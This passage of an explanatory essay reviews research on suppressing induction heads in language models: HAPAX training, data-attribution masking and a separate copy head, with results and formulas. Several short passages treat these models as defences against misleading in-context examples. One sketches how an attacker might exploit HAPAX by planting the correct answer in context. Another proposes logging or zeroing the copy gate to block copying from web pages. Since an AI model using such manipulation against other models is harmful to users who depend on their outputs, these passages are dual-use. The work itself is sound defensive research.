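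HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. A token counts towards the loss only if it completes a new pair, so a model that copied whatever followed the same word last time would be wrong. In the example, training would penalise an induction head for predicting "sat" after the second "cat".

By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, versus only two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

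HAPAX did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. It was worse on 23 of the 24 such tasks with a statistically significant difference. When the task was to pick the first of three words, HAPAX succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

HAPAX did much better on tasks whose answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. Of the 21 tasks with a significant difference, HAPAX won 13 (13 of 22 in the revised version). If learning from examples required strong induction heads, HAPAX should have lost nearly all of these tasks, but the result was close to even.

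Even on these tasks, the right answer sometimes appears in the examples by chance, especially when there are only a few possible labels. The researchers therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained it. HAPAX then scored higher on 24 of 25 tasks, or 26 of 28 in the revised version. The table shows some of the original results as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer never in examples | HAPAX, answer never in examples |
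|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Word to capital letters | 79.1 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 62.2 |
| News topic | 34.5 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 | 2.8 | 35.4 |

The sentiment results come closest to testing an attack. Sentiment tasks usually have just two labels, and if this one does, leaving out the right answer means that all five examples carry the wrong label. The ordinary model almost always gave that label. HAPAX gave a different answer far more often, which might suggest that weaker copying protects a model against misleading examples.

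But another explanation is less favorable to HAPAX. The same punctuation normally comes before every label, so HAPAX training discourages the model from giving a label that has already appeared after that punctuation. That would explain why HAPAX did better when the right label was missing from the examples than when it was present. An attacker might be able to exploit this by putting the right answer in the context so that the model avoids it.

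The loss-based measure of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues used became negative in the HAPAX model. But when Sahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that an induction head couldn't predict, they found no significant difference between the two models. The usual measure mostly reflects exact copying, so an experiment that lowers it may not affect other learning from examples.

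### Other heads take over

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added a penalty to the training loss for attention that matches the induction pattern. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random tokens by reading the information from a neighbouring position. In another attempt, on a 160-million-parameter model, they reset the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. Training then produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn some way of copying as long as the training text rewards it.

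HAPAX didn't eliminate prefix matching, perhaps because models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test this, the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer containing such a head into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the random model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which is still low but shows that later heads can begin to match prefixes without being trained to.

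*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes an attempt to slow the formation of induction heads by changing the training data. The researchers estimated how much each training sample contributed to a chosen head, then retrained the model with the most influential samples masked so that it didn't learn from them. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files. The head formed later but eventually reached about the same strength. Even when the researchers masked a random 95% of samples during the period when the head normally forms, the head's score kept rising.

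They also looked at the other heads. In a 14-million-parameter model, scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In a 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, which the researchers describe as compensation. They call these observations preliminary and didn't test whether weakening one head caused the others to strengthen.

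The study also found that deleting influential samples lowered in-context learning, and presented this as causal evidence that induction heads support it. But it measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and Sahin and colleagues found that a very similar measure mostly reflects exact copying.

Copying will therefore probably return if a developer ablates a model's induction heads once and then trains the model further on ordinary text.

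### Moving the copying into its own component

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, set out to make copying better, and ended up with fewer induction heads. They added a copy head after the model's last layer. It chooses a position in the context and proposes the token found there, while the model's usual output stage proposes tokens from the whole vocabulary. The final probability of a token $v$ mixes the two:

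$$p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v)+\lambda_t\sum_{j\le t:\,x_j=v}\alpha_t(j),\qquad \lambda_t=c_t(1-s_t).$$

Here $\alpha_t(j)$ is the weight the copy head gives to position $j$. The gate $c_t$ is the probability the usual output stage assigns to a special "copy" token. The number $s_t$ is the weight the copy head gives to a sink, which it uses when nothing in the context is worth copying.

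If $c_t$ is 0.6 and $s_t$ is 0.1, then $\lambda_t$ is 0.54. A token with a probability of 5% under the vocabulary distribution and 90% under the copy head then has a combined probability of about 51%. Godey and Artzi give the model no explicit signal for when to copy. It learns this from ordinary next-token prediction.

In tests of 1.7-billion-parameter models on a short random sequence given twice, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while the models with a copy head had 4. The copy-head models with full attention repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. On the longest sequence, the ordinary full-attention model did worse than if it had assigned every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The copy head increased the parameter count by about 0.5%.

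Godey and Artzi point out that the gate makes the decision to copy visible. They use this to analyse the model, not to secure it, so the security uses described here are inferred. Software running such a model could log $\lambda_t$ for every token, along with the positions the copy head selected. It could stop the head from copying text from a web page by setting the head's weights on the page's tokens to zero, or switch the head off entirely by setting $\lambda_t$ to zero. Doing the same in an ordinary model would mean finding every head that copies, and other heads might then start copying in their place.

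I would not expect much from this as an alarm, however: ordinary text is full of copying. -
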